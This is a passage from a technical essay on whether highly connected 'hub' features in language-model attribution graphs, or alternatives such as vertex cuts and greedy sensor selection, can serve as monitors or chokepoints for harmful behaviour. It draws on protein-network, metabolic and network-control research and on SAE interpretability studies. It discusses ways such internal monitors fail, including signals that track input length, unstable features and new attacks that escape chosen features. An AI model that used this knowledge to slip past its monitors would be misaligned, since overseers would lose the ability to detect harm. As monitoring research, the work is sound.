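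Zotenko and colleagues' own explanation is that essential proteins come in groups. Cells depend on certain densely connected groups of proteins, such as those that build ribosomes, whose members have many links because they link to one another. Depending on the network, 76 to 85% of hubs in such groups were essential, compared with 13 to 35% of other hubs. Part of this gap follows from the method, which picks out groups that contain many essential proteins. They therefore reassigned essentiality at random among proteins with similar numbers of links and repeated the procedure. On average, 25 to 51% of hubs outside the groups were then labeled essential, so the real gap is larger than the method alone would produce.

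Later work supports the idea of groups but doesn't make connectivity irrelevant. In *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules*, Song and Singh (2013) counted each protein's links within its own biological process separately from its links to proteins in other processes. In a network of direct physical contacts, the number of links within the same process had a rank correlation of 0.25 with essentiality, while the number of links to other processes had a correlation of zero. But even within essential complexes, the essential proteins had more links than the non-essential ones.

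Hubs may matter only because they have more connections, which is another reason to compare ablating hubs in AI models with removing equally many random connections, as Jagdev and colleagues did. If the explanation based on groups also applies to AI models, engineers should look for the group of features that performs a vital function. A feature's total number of connections would be only a rough guide to that group.

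### Study bias

Some protein hubs may have many recorded links because researchers have studied them more often. *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* distinguishes this study bias from technical bias, which comes from the measuring method. A typical experiment uses one protein as bait and records which others stick to it. A protein involved in cancer serves as bait in many experiments, and each experiment adds recorded partners, some of them false.

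Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, combined human data from 41,862 studies. How often a protein had served as bait correlated with its number of links (r = 0.57). They then simulated an extreme case in which no proteins interact. Each test had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,700, and proteins served as bait as unevenly as in real studies. With 16,777 proteins, every test adds about ten false partners to the bait, so a protein tested 100 times ends up with more than 900. The resulting network had hubs and a power-law distribution of links, although every link was false.

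The simulation shows that bias could produce such hubs, but real protein networks may still have them. When Blumenthal and colleagues corrected the real data by counting only the links that proteins gained when they weren't the bait, chaperones replaced cancer proteins as the top hubs. Chaperones help other proteins fold and plausibly do have many partners. But two other corrections produced different lists, and the researchers say that nobody can yet reliably separate the bias from the biology.

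The link between hubs and essentiality may be partly an artefact of the same kind. *Towards the identification of essential genes using targeted genome sequencing* found that 42% of the most connected 5% of yeast proteins were essential, against about 17% expected by chance. It also describes the objection that small experiments had favoured essential genes and that the relationship disappeared in whole-genome screens. He and Zhang reply that those screens contain many false interactions, which would hide a real relationship. Zotenko and colleagues lend this some support, since they found a clear relationship in another network built only from large-scale experiments. Study bias probably explains some, but not all, of the apparent importance of protein hubs.

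The AI equivalent would be a map built from the prompts and features that researchers find interesting. Features active on popular test prompts would have more recorded connections than features active on prompts nobody has traced. Kendiukhov draws this parallel himself. Tracing only features with biological labels would have missed 8 of his 20 most connected features. Testing every feature on the same broad sample of inputs avoids the problem.

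### Hubs that fit every category

Even genuine hubs can mislead a classifier. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, examined programs that predict what a gene does from the genes it is linked to. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen gene with the function ranks above a randomly chosen gene without it (0.5 is guessing). They ranked genes once, roughly by how many functions each was already known to have, and used that ranking as the prediction for all 10,127 functional groups. The average AUC was 0.90. The test is circular, because they built the ranking from the same known functions they scored it against, but it shows that a ranking can score well with no information specific to any one function.

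In a real protein interaction network, a standard program for predicting gene function achieved an AUC of 0.70. Ranking genes by their number of links, and using the same ranking for every function, achieved 0.63. The two methods also tended to do well on the same functions, with a correlation of 0.95. Most of the program's apparent skill could therefore have come from ranking hubs highly for every function.

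A hub-based monitor could be equally misleading. If a hub is more active on long or difficult requests, and the harmful examples in a test set happen to be longer, the hub will score above chance at detecting fraud, hacking and weapons requests. A better control than random guessing would be one fixed ranking of the inputs, for example by length, used for every category of harm.

### What an always-on feature can still carry

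The main reply is that recording only whether a feature is active is a crude way to read it. A meter on the house's main cable can help tell an oven from a lamp, because the oven draws far more current. Suppose the hub in the earlier example rises above some high level on 30% of harmful inputs and only 0.5% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio above that level is 60, and the probability of harm is again 5.7%. A feature's full activation always has at least as much mutual information with harm as its on/off state, because the activation determines the state.

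In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined features active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in the open model Gemma 2 2B. Many researchers had suspected that these features were by-products of SAE training. When Sun and colleagues removed these features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, it learned far fewer frequently active features. Removing the directions of an equal number of rarer features had no such effect, so the frequent activity seems to come from the model itself.

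For some of these features, the strength of the activation carries information. The combined activation of one pair closely tracked how uncertain the model was about its next token, and ablating the pair's directions changed that uncertainty. Other features tracked how far the current token was from the start of a sentence or paragraph. A monitor for invented facts might be able to use the uncertainty signal, but a token's position is unlikely to reveal a dangerous request.

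Many of the features also form pairs with nearly opposite vectors, so the SAE uses two features to describe a single line. Knowing that one of the pair is active reveals little unless we also know which one, since that gives the model's position on the line.

Some pairs also seem to change their meaning from text to text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers steered the model towards one side of each pair and asked another model to judge which side's examples the output resembled. For the pairs that worked best, the judge was unsure in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from a different one. This counts against the claim that hubs are uninformative, because the features carry specific information, but it also makes them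 harder to use for monitoring. An alarm with a fixed threshold would mean something different in every conversation unless the monitor also read the surrounding features.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the frequently active features, and they think some may be noisy mixtures of rarer ones. They also chose features by how often the features are active and didn't count their connections. Their results show that some always-on features aren't noise, but leave open whether hubs can detect harm.

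A direct test of this argument would compare hubs from a measured graph with less connected features that are active equally often. The two groups would have the same number of features and the same false-alarm rate, and would be tested on harmful inputs from sources not used to set the thresholds. Researchers would first record only whether each hub was active, then how strongly, and then its activity together with that of its neighbours. If the likelihood ratios stayed near 1 even with this added detail, or rose equally for every kind of harm, the argument against hubs would hold. It would fail if a hub's strength or direction distinguished one kind of harm from others and improved detection even when the monitor already used the best specific features.

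## The case for choosing sets of features by another criterion

Supporters and critics of hubs both rank features by their connections, but disagree about whether the top-ranked ones are useful. A third approach is to pick one outcome to detect or prevent, then look for the features that every route to that outcome passes through, regardless of how many connections they have.

### Blocking every route to one outcome

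Suppose a model's inputs feed two features, H and P. H feeds six features, T1 to T6, that take part in harmless tasks, and also feeds a feature M. P feeds only M, and M feeds only X, the outcome to prevent.

| Feature | Arrows lead to | Fan-out | Can the inputs still reach X without it? | Other features that lose their only input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | T1 to T6, M | 7 | Yes, through P and M | T1 to T6 |
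| P | M | 1 | Yes, through H and M | none |
| M | X | 1 | No | none |

An engineer who ranked these features by fan-out would remove H, which would disrupt six harmless tasks and leave a route to X open. Removing M instead would block X and disrupt nothing else.

M lies on every route from the inputs to X, so it is a vertex cut by itself. A single node like this is called a dominator of X. H dominates each of T1 to T6, so it is a chokepoint for those six features but not for X.

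Menger's theorem gives the size of the smallest cut, meaning the fewest nodes that block every route from the start to the end. If no arrow runs directly between them, that size equals the largest number of routes that share no nodes along the way. The cut can't be smaller, because each of those routes needs its own blocked node. In the graph above, both routes to X go through M, so blocking M is enough. If P also had an arrow straight to X, the route through P and the route through H and M would share no nodes along the way, and any cut would need at least two nodes. M and P would work, and so would H and P, but only M and P would leave T1 to T6 unaffected. Standard algorithms can find the cut with the lowest total weight in a large graph once someone has given every node a weight, such as the number of other tasks that depend on it.

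A set of features that is on every route to X passes only the first of the four tests for a useful chokepoint. The inputs are on every route too, but they are useless as an alarm.

Cuts also don't account for the strength of connections. If M becomes active only when its total input is above 4, and H supplies 3 and P supplies 2, removing either H or P keeps M inactive, even though a route through the other remains. A cut is enough to stop the inputs from influencing X, but a smaller intervention sometimes works, and only an ablation experiment can show whether it does.

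### Choke points in metabolism

Drug researchers have used a similar idea to look for weak points in parasites. Yeh, Hanekamp and colleagues (2004), in *Computational Analysis of Plasmodium falciparum Metabolism*, mapped the chemical reactions in the deadliest malaria parasite. They called a reaction a choke point if it is the only one that consumes a substance or the only one that makes it. Blocking such a reaction should either let a possibly toxic substance build up or starve the parasite of something it needs.

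All three enzymes targeted by clinically proven malaria drugs were choke points, as were 21 of 24 other targets supported by biological evidence. But 216 of the 303 enzymes in the analysis, or 71%, were choke points, so about 19 of the 27 targets would have been choke points by chance, compared with the actual 24. Known or proposed targets made up 11.2% of choke points and 3.4% of other enzymes. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.023), but selecting choke points still leaves a very long list of candidates.

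A drug that blocks a parasite's enzyme may also harm the patient if humans have a similar enzyme. A second criterion therefore excluded choke points with significant similarity to any human protein, which narrowed the list from 216 to 30. Of the 27 targets, 30% had no such similarity, compared with about 11% of the other enzymes. In *LeishCyc*, a database for the parasite *Leishmania major*, the choke-point reactions involve 132 genes, of which 31 have no human counterpart. Engineers could similarly look first for features that block a harmful behaviour, then discard any that useful behaviours depend on.

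These choke points are not full vertex cuts, however. Disabling one cuts the only path to or from a single metabolite (a substance in the cell), according to MetaCyc's *Chokepoint Reaction Finder*. Yeh and colleagues explain that a choke point might not be essential, because the parasite may not need that metabolite or may have another pathway to the same end product. They also warn that some choke points are artefacts of an incomplete map, because an unidentified second enzyme may do the same job. A missing feature or edge in an attribution graph could produce a false chokepoint in the same way.

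### Sets that spread a signal or break up a network

Network scientists have also compared degree with other ways of choosing nodes. In *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks* (2010), Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues simulated epidemics on four real networks, including one of patients in Swedish hospitals and one of 3.4 million members of a blogging site. They started outbreaks at different nodes, one at a time, and recorded how many other nodes each outbreak infected.

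Their alternative to degree was a node's k-shell, which measures how deep in the network it is. To find it, they removed every node with one link and repeated this until every remaining node had at least two. The removed nodes form shell 1. Doing the same for nodes with two or fewer links gives shell 2, and so on for higher numbers. The last nodes removed form the core. A hub whose neighbours mostly have no other links loses most of its links early and ends up in an outer shell.

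Many hubs were in outer shells and spread the infection poorly. Nodes in the same shell caused outbreaks of similar size whatever their degree. A node's shell predicted outbreak size best, followed by its degree and then its betweenness. Core nodes also tended to catch an infection earlier when it started elsewhere, which is the more relevant result for monitoring.

But choosing the best individual nodes did not produce the best group. When Kitsak and colleagues started an outbreak at several nodes at once in the hospital network, the highest-degree nodes infected more people than the nodes deepest in the core, which are close together and so tend to infect the same people. The best approach was to choose top-ranked nodes by either measure, with no two directly linked.

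They also rewired the real networks at random while keeping each node's number of links. All the hubs then moved into the core, and a node's shell gave the same information as its degree. So whether degree is good enough depends on how a network is wired, which researchers could check in a feature graph by computing its shells.

Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, looked for the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network apart. Finding it exactly in a large network is impractical, so they scored each node by its collective influence:

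CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × Σ (kⱼ − 1)

Here k is a node's number of links, and the sum runs over all nodes j that are exactly a chosen distance from i, counted in steps. With the distance set to one step, a node with three links, each leading to a hub with 21 links, scores 2 × (3 × 20) = 120. A node with 20 links, of which 16 lead to dead ends and four lead to nodes with two links, scores 19 × 4 = 76, so the first node has more influence despite having fewer links. The algorithm removes the node with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats. With the distance set to zero, it ranks nodes by their number of links.

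On a network of Twitter users, the method counted links up to five steps away and broke the network apart completely. Removing the same number of users by degree, PageRank or k-shell still left 30 to 70% of the network connected, and those rankings needed about 50% more removals to break it apart completely. Most of the hubs were linked to one another, so removing one after another was partly redundant. The optimal sets included many nodes that had few links but were surrounded by hubs.

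This weakens the case for targeting hubs, because doing so isn't even the most efficient way to destroy a network. But it doesn't show how to find a chokepoint for one behaviour, since breaking up a model's whole feature graph would presumably stop the harmless behaviours along with the harmful one. The theory also strictly holds only for networks with few short loops. Morone and Makse expect it to work on real networks if loops aren't too dense, but a graph with hundreds of edges per feature may well not meet that condition.

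### Choosing a set of monitors

Monitoring doesn't require blocking anything, so developers can use a simpler criterion and choose the set of features that together detect the most. Engineers face the same problem when they decide where to put a limited number of sensors in a city's water pipes.

For example, suppose feature U is active on harmful test inputs 1 to 6, V on inputs 2 to 6, and W on inputs 7 to 9. U and V each detect more inputs than W, but together they detect only six, while U and W detect nine. A greedy algorithm finds the better pair by choosing U first and then the feature that detects the most inputs U misses.

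Greedy selection works well here because of diminishing returns. If f(S) is the number of harmful inputs that a set S detects, and B contains all the features in A and perhaps others, then for any further feature x outside B

f(A + x) − f(A) ≥ f(B + x) − f(B)

This condition means that adding a feature to a small set raises f at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. If the condition holds, adding a feature never lowers f, and every feature counts equally toward the size limit, then the greedy set is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best set of that size could achieve.

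Choosing features is harder when some cause more false alarms than others. Suppose the limit is 100 false alarms a day. One feature detects two harmful inputs and causes one false alarm, while another detects 100 and causes 100. An algorithm that always picks the feature with the most detections per false alarm takes the first. Adding the second would then exceed the limit, so the algorithm detects two inputs instead of 100. Stanford's *Outbreak Detection in Networks*, a set of course notes, uses a similar example to introduce an algorithm by Leskovec and colleagues (2007). Applied here, it would run the greedy search twice, once counting only detections and once using detections per false alarm, and keep the better result. This guarantees at least about 32% of the best possible result, half the 63% guaranteed when all features cause equally many false alarms. The algorithm is also fast because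 a feature's added value can only fall as the set grows, so it can skip rechecking any feature whose earlier value is already too low to be chosen.

This method doesn't use connectivity. A hub would enter the set only if it detected harmful inputs that the other features missed, without raising too many false alarms. But the guarantee covers only the inputs used to choose the set, so a new kind of attack could escape all the chosen features. The guarantee also depends on each feature being useful on its own. If two features indicate harm only when both are active, adding one alone gains nothing, so a greedy search may never find the pair.

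The same difficulty is more serious for control. Removing the six "an" neurons described earlier has increasing returns, because it does serious damage only when several are removed together. A greedy search that tested one removal at a time could wrongly rate all six as unimportant.

Bacik, Schaub and colleagues (2016), in *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, avoided this problem by testing every pair of neurons. They simulated a signal diffusing through the wiring diagram of a roundworm's 279 connected neurons. They then removed each neuron, and each of the 38,781 possible pairs, in turn and measured how much this changed the groups of neurons that retain the signal.

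Only seven single-neuron removals made a major difference to how robust those groups were. Some of the most disruptive neurons belonged to a class whose connections have few alternative routes. The two neurons with the most connections also had large effects, so hubs still mattered. Removing some pairs did much more damage than their separate effects would suggest. These results concern simulated signal flow, not the worm's behaviour, but they show why removing neurons one at a time can miss an important set. Testing every pair is feasible for 279 neurons, but 30 million features have about 450 trillion pairs, which is far too many to test.

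### Controlling a whole network

One of the best-known results against hubs comes from control theory. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, asked how many nodes an outside controller must drive to move a network from any state to any other. They assumed that the states of the nodes change according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x lists the states of all the nodes, A contains the strengths of the connections between them, u contains the controller's signals, and B determines which nodes receive those signals.

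A hub with three followers shows why driving the hub isn't enough. Suppose all the nodes start at zero, and the hub's connection to the second follower is twice as strong as its connection to the first. Whatever signal the hub receives, the second follower's value will always be twice the first's, so no signal can set them to 5 and 3. The controller must drive the hub and two of its followers separately.

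The general rule uses a maximum matching, the largest set of arrows in which no two share a starting node or an ending node. A node is matched if one of these arrows points to it, and the controller must drive every unmatched node. Because no two arrows in the matching start at the same node, each node can pass independent control to only one other, however many arrows leave it.

Liu and colleagues applied the rule to 37 real networks. Roughly 80% of the nodes in gene regulation networks needed separate control, compared with about 17% of the roundworm's neurons. These driver nodes tended not to be hubs, and their average degree was below or close to the network's average. In two kinds of simulated network, the least connected third of nodes contained far more drivers than the most connected third. The number of drivers depended mainly on how many arrows enter and leave each node, and it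 hardly changed when the researchers rewired the arrows while preserving those counts.

Full control is a different goal from blocking one outcome, so this finding is not a reason to intervene on features with few connections. In the graph with H and M, there are 11 nodes, counting the inputs as one, and a maximum matching has four arrows. Full control therefore takes seven drivers: the inputs, either H or P, and five of the six T features. M is never a driver, although it is the only feature that blocks X.

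Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, objected to the assumed dynamics. In the equation above, a node with no incoming influence and no arrow to itself keeps its value forever. Real nodes usually don't. Proteins break down, for example, and neurons return to rest. Cowan and colleagues added a term −pᵢxᵢ that makes each node's value decay at its own rate. Mathematically, this gives every node an arrow to itself. Those arrows form a maximum matching that covers every node, so a single control signal is enough for any network, provided it enters at a set of nodes from which all the others are downstream.

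Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that one signal could control a cell mathematically true but neither reasonable nor practical. They argue that it casts doubt on applying the method to real networks in this way.

Liu and Barabási replied in their 2015 review, *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, that if every node decays at exactly the same rate, the number of drivers is the same as with no decay. The single-signal result requires the rates to vary independently. They also distinguished control that is possible in principle from control that is possible with reasonable effort. With one driver, the effort needed to push a network in its most difficult direction grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

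Other dynamics can reverse the finding about hubs. In *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011), Nepusz and Vicsek put the changing quantities on the connections instead of the nodes, so a node can send different information along each outgoing connection. Driver nodes then tend to be hubs with many outgoing connections.

The objection from dynamics is convincing, especially for language models. Within one pass through the network, the model computes a feature once for each token, and the feature doesn't drift or decay over time. The model also often turns negative totals into zero. Neither the original equation nor Cowan and colleagues' version describes this behavior, so the result that drivers avoid hubs is poor evidence about where to steer a model.

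### The cost of finding a cut for each behaviour

Vertex cuts avoid these problems because they depend only on which routes exist, but each cut blocks only one outcome. An engineer who wants to prevent fraud, hacking and weapons requests needs a definition of each, a graph of how the model produces it, and a separate cut.

The cuts may also be large. If the inputs reach X through three layers of 300 features, and every feature feeds every feature in the next layer, there are 300 routes with no features in common. By Menger's theorem, the smallest cut contains 300 features, as many as an entire layer. The residual stream also lets an early feature affect the output directly, bypassing the features in between, so a cut may need features from many depths.

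Researchers can make a graph sparser by deleting its weak edges, but cuts in the pruned graph may look smaller than they really are, because the deleted routes can still carry some of the behaviour. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so a cut for the behaviour in general has to block the routes in many graphs. Even then, the model might produce the behaviour in another way.

An approximate cut, like the six "an" neurons, could still be useful. A set that detects 90% of known cases with few false alarms may be good enough for a monitor. Either kind of set has to be tested on examples of the behaviour, but researchers can find hubs without any examples. This remains an advantage when the danger is a behaviour that nobody has thought to define.

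## How far a feature's connectivity can be measured

Hubs can be found without any examples of harmful behaviour, but this is an advantage only if different tools would find the same hubs in the same model. Researchers train and configure the tools that define features and most of the connections between them, so the number of connections a feature has may depend partly on the tool.

### A count of every edge from one layer

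Kendiukhov's map of the cell model Geneformer gives the most complete count, with 1.39 million edges from features in layer 5 to features in layers 6, 11 and 17. The layer 5 features averaged 343 edges each, with a median of 284. The most connected feature had 2,138 edges, but only 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000, and eight had none.

Kendiukhov's counts show that the model's connectivity is only mildly concentrated, although he describes it as concentrated in about 70 hubs. The 20 most connected features he lists have 32,044 edges in total. The other 52 hubs must have between 1,001 and 1,327 each, so all 72 together have 6 to 7% of the edges. The top feature has about six times the average number of edges, whereas hubs in the scale-free networks that Albert and colleagues attacked can have 25 times the average.

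The counts also depend on the threshold of 0.5 standard deviations. In a companion study of the same model, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), 41.4% of edges exceeded 1 standard deviation and 4.3% exceeded 2. Doubling the threshold would therefore remove 59% of the edges, and quadrupling it would remove 96%. Features wouldn't all lose the same proportion of edges, so their ranking could change too.

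### The advantage of being early

The companion study traced only 120 features, 30 well-labelled ones in each of four layers, but it used 200 cells instead of 20 and measured every later layer. The feature with the most outgoing edges, 8,028, was in layer 0. Kendiukhov concludes that hubs in early layers affect much of the network. However, a feature in layer 0 can affect 17 later layers, while one in layer 15 can affect only two.

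| Source layer | Later layers | Edges per feature | Edges per feature per later layer | Edges per feature in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2,459 | 145 | 200–215 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,389 | 116 | 191 |
| 11 | 6 | 1,033 | 172 | 223 |
| 15 | 2 | 615 | 308 | 279 |

Features in layer 15 have the most connections per later layer, on average. Effects mostly fade with distance, which lowers the averages for early layers, but layer 15 also leads when we count only connections to the next layer. Kendiukhov does compare connections per later layer for a second cell model, scGPT, and finds the most in the middle of the network.

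Fan-in has the opposite bias, toward later layers. The features with the highest fan-in were in layer 16 and responded to 88 to 93 of the 120 ablated features. Kendiukhov suggests that this layer brings together many earlier computations, but it is also one of only two layers, 16 and 17, that come after all four source layers. A feature in layer 3 could have had a fan-in of at most 30, because the study ablated only 30 features in earlier layers.

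The companion study's numbers are also inconsistent. It gives a total of 52,116 edges, but its counts for the four source layers add up to 164,872. The exhaustive study attributes the 52,116 edges to 30 features, an average of 1,737 each, although the companion study traced 120 features.

The layer-by-layer counts are probably more reliable, because they agree with the exhaustive study. In the companion study, the average layer-5 feature had 191 edges to layer 6 and 62 to layer 17. The exhaustive study's totals give averages of 171 and 63. The results are close even though the two studies used very different numbers of cells and chose their features differently, so average connectivity seems repeatable when the model, the SAEs and the cell type stay the same.

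### Other dictionaries and other inputs

Those SAEs were trained on K562 cells, a line of human leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov also traced the same 200 K562 cells using SAEs trained on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from other tissues. With these SAEs, features had 18 to 21% more edges between most pairs of layers, and the top hub changed from a feature labelled "Golgi Organization" to one labelled "Histone Modification". But the study traced only 30 features per layer from each set of SAEs, and the most connected feature may not have been among them, so this doesn't prove that the two sets have different hubs.

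The choice of input made a larger difference. With the same model and the same mixed-tissue SAEs, the average layer-0 feature had 236 edges to layer 5 when the model processed K562 cells, but only 75 when it processed immune, kidney and lung cells. A feature could similarly be a hub when a model processes computer code but have few effects when it processes medical questions.

Agreement between two definitions of an edge would make a hub more credible. Kendiukhov compared his ablation edges with a graph linking features that tend to be active together. Between 91 and 95% of the features that responded to ablation also appeared as targets in the second graph. He considers this a validation of both methods, but a random list of features would overlap with the second graph's targets about as much, because those targets include 89 to 95% of all the features in the layers he compared.

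### How a selection rule creates edges

The Geneformer SAEs use a rule called TopK. The encoder scores all 4,608 features, and the SAE keeps the k highest positive scores (here k = 32) as activations and sets the rest to zero. The lowest score kept is the cutoff, and a feature just below it has an activation of exactly zero.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines how this rule affects measurements of connectivity. Suppose an SAE has four features and keeps two. Ablating a feature in the previous layer lowers feature B's score by 0.2 and doesn't change the other scores.

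| Feature | Score before | Score after | True activation | Standard prediction | Margin graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | stays at 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | falls from 3.0 to 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| C | 2.9 | 2.9 | rises from 0 to 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |
| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |

B falls below C and loses its place, so a change of 0.2 in one score changes two activations by about 3 each. The ablated feature appears to affect C strongly, although it didn't change C's score.

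A standard attribution graph between two SAEs misses this. It uses derivatives to predict how much each score will change, then applies those changes only to the features selected before the ablation. In the example, it predicts a small drop in B and no change in C.

Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to every feature's score and then selects the top k again. A feature's margin is how far its score can move before its selection changes. B's score is 0.1 above C's, so B's margin is 0.1, and a drop of 0.2 is enough to remove it from the top k.

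Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering two consecutive layers of a small Pythia language model. Ablating one feature changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the total squared change in activations. Such changes are common because many features are close to the selection cutoff. The nearest unselected feature was typically only 0.008 to 0.018 below the cutoff, which was 6 to 15% of the highest score.

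Li measured each prediction's error as a fraction of the true change, so a perfect prediction scores 0 and a prediction of no change scores 1. On the main pair of SAEs, the standard graph's median error was 0.739 and the margin graph's was 0.121. The margin graph's remaining error comes from curvature in the model's computation, because derivatives give only a straight-line approximation. The margin graph lost its advantage when Li ablated all 16 active features at once, with an error of 0.670 compared with 0.631 for the standard graph.

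ReLU SAEs had much less of this problem. A ReLU SAE keeps every positive score, so a feature's activation grows smoothly from zero instead of jumping. On one pair of ReLU SAEs, the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change, and the standard graph's error was 0.075. That error was 0.794 for a pair of TopK SAEs covering the same layers of the same model, so most of the instability came from the type of SAE.

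Kendiukhov reran the model after each ablation instead of relying on derivatives, so the standard graph's errors don't affect his counts. But he read the results through TopK SAEs, so some of his edges could be cases like C, where a feature enters the selection because another has dropped out. In the companion study, ablation lowered the later feature's activation in 80% of edges and raised it in the rest. Kendiukhov thinks the ablated features had been suppressing the ones that rose, but features that fill vacant places in the selection would also rise. Nobody has measured how many of the edges arise this way.

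Strong features may also have more edges simply because ablating them disturbs the network more. When Li reduced a feature's activation by 10% instead of removing it, the next selection changed in only 19 to 25% of cases. A useful control would be to subtract a random vector of the same size from the residual stream and count the resulting edges.

### Accurate about the SAE, less accurate about the model

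In Li's test on subject–verb agreement, better predictions of feature activations did not give better predictions of the model's behaviour, measured as its preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one. He inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model and compared the resulting shift in preference with the shift that the real ablation caused. Over 4,893 ablations, the average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which was worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change at all.

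The explanation is the part of the activation vector that the SAE doesn't capture. When one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction changes abruptly, but the model's activations may barely move. The uncaptured part must then change in the opposite direction to make up the difference. On the TopK pairs, the change from features that entered or left was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the total change in the model's activations. Li's test held the uncaptured part at its old value, so it could not cancel the excess.

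An edge can therefore correctly describe a change in an SAE's output that has little effect on the model. In the test, the entering features accounted for only 8% of the ablation's effect on the verb preference. A hub whose edges mostly lead to features near the cutoff could have a large fan-out but little influence on what the model writes.

### What survives a new training seed

SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different dictionaries. Li trained SAEs from several seeds on the same two layers of Pythia-70M and measured how much of one attribution graph he could rebuild from another. When he matched each feature with at most one counterpart, he recovered 22% of the graph, measured by the sum of its squared edge weights. When he described each feature as a combination of several features from the other dictionary, he recovered 57%. He could match only a fifth of the decoder vectors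 to a single counterpart.

Li recovered 85% of the part of the graph that involves one dictionary's active features using everything in the other dictionary, but only 47% using just the other dictionary's active features, as in a normal attribution graph. Restoring the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Two SAEs with the same starting point showed a similar loss when they saw the training data in a different order.

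The two dictionaries therefore share much of the pattern of connections but divide it into nodes differently. A hub in one dictionary could correspond to several moderately connected features in another. Li didn't compare lists of hubs, so we don't know how often this happens. A name like "feature 898" identifies an entry in one trained dictionary, so an engineer who retrains the SAE may have no single feature to attach the old monitor to.

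### Interference between weights

Counting connections from the model's weights avoids the dependence on inputs, but includes unused connections, which Ameisen and colleagues call interference. These arise from superposition, in which a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so unrelated features overlap. For example, three directions in two dimensions are farthest apart when separated by 120 degrees, and each pair of unit vectors then has a dot product of −0.5. Someone who treated these dot products as connections would conclude that each feature inhibits the other two.

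*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of these weights, which are really present in the network but don't help it and can make its predictions worse. The researchers trained a toy network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then trained it again from another seed. The useful weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Training with several seeds could therefore help separate useful weights from interference weights.

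In a more realistic toy network, some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so discarding small weights wouldn't remove all the interference. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary. They also say they studied attribution graphs for single prompts, instead of mapping the whole model, mainly to avoid interference.

Their later paper, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), found the same problem in a language model. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated all 331 million direct weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which they call virtual weights because the model never stores them separately. For the token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest virtual weight to an output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the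 training text. The strongest apparent connection from "IN" to an output token therefore only makes the model's predictions worse.

The researchers scored each weight on its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it raises the prediction error. They found helpful and harmful weights at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a total of about 3.3 nats at the end of training.

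Large weights can also cancel each other out. One feature in the tiny model was active mainly on line breaks, but its largest positive inputs came from token positions. A second route, through attention, carried position information with the opposite sign, and the two contributions added up to a nearly constant value. A count of incoming weights would include hundreds of these connections, even though their combined contribution barely changes with the input.

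Even with better filtering, the number of edges would depend on the chosen cutoff, because effectiveness varies continuously, with no gap between the weights that matter and those that don't. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% provide 99%. Both cutoffs are reasonable, but the second keeps more than five times as many connections. The researchers suspect that choosing better features would help more than improving the filter.

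Some methods keep only unusually large weights. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses weights to describe what features respond to, and treats a connection as meaningful only if its weight is an outlier, at least three standard deviations from the average. The paper found that even these connections don't always hold across contexts. This rule would also be a poor way to look for hubs, because a feature with thousands of equally strong inputs has no outliers and would appear to have no connections.

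### Influence through attention

Attribution graphs for single prompts avoid interference, but they leave out some connections the model uses. Because they hold the attention patterns fixed, they don't show why attention moved information from one token to another.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word.

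A transformer layer has several attention heads, each of which separately computes how much a token draws on each earlier token. A head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying information from the current token (the query) by information from the earlier one (the key). Kamath and colleagues rewrote the query and the key as sums of SAE features, which turns the score into a sum of contributions from pairs of features. One important pair had a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle in both the query and the key. When they removed that feature from the "Sally" side of the calculation in selected heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

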